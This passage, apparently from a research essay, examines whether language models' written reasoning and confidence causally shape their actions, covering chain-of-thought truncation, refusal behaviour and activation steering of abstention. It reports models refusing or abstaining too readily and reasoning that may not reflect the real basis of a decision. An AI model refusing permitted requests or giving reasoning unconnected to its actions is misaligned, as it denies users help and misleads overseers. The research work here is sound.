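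| Numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes after the boundary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly mattered more, but changing half the numbers in the later text still altered 28% of answers. The comparison was also biased towards finding a larger effect for the earlier text. The researchers removed everything after the boundary when they changed numbers before it, so the model had no later text that could reveal the error, whereas it could still read the intact earlier reasoning when they changed numbers after the boundary.

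Researchers could make similar cuts in Shang and colleagues' tests of agents, stopping the model before it mentions the risk and forcing it to act. This could help show whether the written warnings influenced the action or came after the decision.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) applies a similar method to harmful requests. In four models, the decision to comply or refuse varied little after the first 20% of the reasoning. Reasoning did not make any model consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three tended to comply too readily, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse too readily. In signal detection terms, reasoning mostly moved the criterion for refusing and did not make the models better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

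Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, report that models' answers often didn't depend on the content of their reasoning, even when it was long and detailed. This is compatible with the strong effect of Okcu and colleagues' inserted sentences, because inserted text can change the action even though the model's original reasoning might have made no difference. Similarly, the Parks could respond to the neighbour's shout even if an hour of discussion wouldn't have changed their decision.

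### Changing a model's confidence

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing an estimate of danger. The danger was a wrong answer, and the protective action was to abstain. They gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to choose if no answer was clearly correct. They measured its confidence in each option by the probability it gave to that option's number, corrected for overconfidence.

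The steering direction came from comparing two sets of 25 questions that the model had answered correctly. In one set, its chosen answer was far ahead of the abstain option, and in the other, the two were nearly level. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Steering towards high confidence reduced this to 7.0%, and steering towards low confidence raised it to 66.5%.

This is strong evidence that the edited activations affect abstention, but weaker evidence that they do so by changing the model's confidence in its answers. The steering direction separated questions by how close the model had come to abstaining, so it may have pushed the model directly towards or away from the fifth option. The same problem would arise if a researcher derived a measure of flood worry by comparing families who nearly left with families who never considered leaving.

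Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate these explanations statistically. They attributed 67% of the effect to confidence moving between the real answers and the abstain option, and 26% to a change in how confidence led to a choice. But the model always chose the option with the highest probability, so moving probability from the abstain option to a real answer is almost the same as changing the choice. The 67% is therefore not proof that a change in belief came first.

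Other results support a role for confidence. The researchers asked GPT-4o the questions first without an abstain option, then with one. When its confidence in the first round was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain in the second. This method measures confidence separately from the choice to abstain, but like other predictions across prompts, it can't rule out a common cause of both.

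Kumaran and colleagues also asked models to rate in words how likely their answers were to be right. In all four models tested, these ratings helped to predict abstention even after accounting for the probabilities of the options. The ratings were worse than those probabilities at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They didn't steer the ratings, so they showed only a correlation between a stated estimate and the action.

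A steering direction built from questions without an abstain option would be a cleaner test. Researchers could compare questions the model was more likely to get right with those it was less likely to get right, check that steering changed its rating in words, and only then offer the chance to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues built their direction from questions with that option because steering usually works best in the setting the direction came from.

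They changed the threshold separately, by telling models how confident they had to be before answering. GPT-4o was too cautious on this test: when it was 80% confident and the instructed threshold was about 46%, it still abstained half the time. In the studies by Wu and by Wang, Zhou and their colleagues, models mostly refused too rarely. The difference may be because abstaining in this test meant asking a more knowledgeable model for help, which may conflict less with a habit of answering.

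The wording of the instructions also affected abstention. Gemma rarely abstained when given the instructions used for GPT-4o, even at high thresholds. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made Gemma always abstain at a threshold of 100%.

### Changing only the danger rating

None of these experiments changed only a model's danger rating and then observed its action. Sun, Min and colleagues' portfolio task would be a simple way to try this. Researchers could stop the model after it rates the market risk, change the rating from 30 to 80, and let it divide its money. The model would read the new number before choosing, unlike a family whose rating a researcher crossed out.

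If the model then invested more cautiously, the written number must have affected its choice. But the model might only have been avoiding a contradiction with what it had apparently just written, without judging the market differently. If it invested as before, it might have formed its own estimate again from the prices.

To test the underlying estimate of danger, researchers could find a steering direction by comparing dangerous and safe situations in which the model has nothing to decide. They could then add this direction when the model faces a choice, and ask for a danger rating in some trials to confirm that the estimate rose. The model should still describe the facts correctly, such as which asset's price was falling. The safe choice should be to act in half the trials, such as by closing a valve, and to do nothing in the other half. Otherwise, an edit that only made the model reluctant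 to act would look like one that made it respond to danger.
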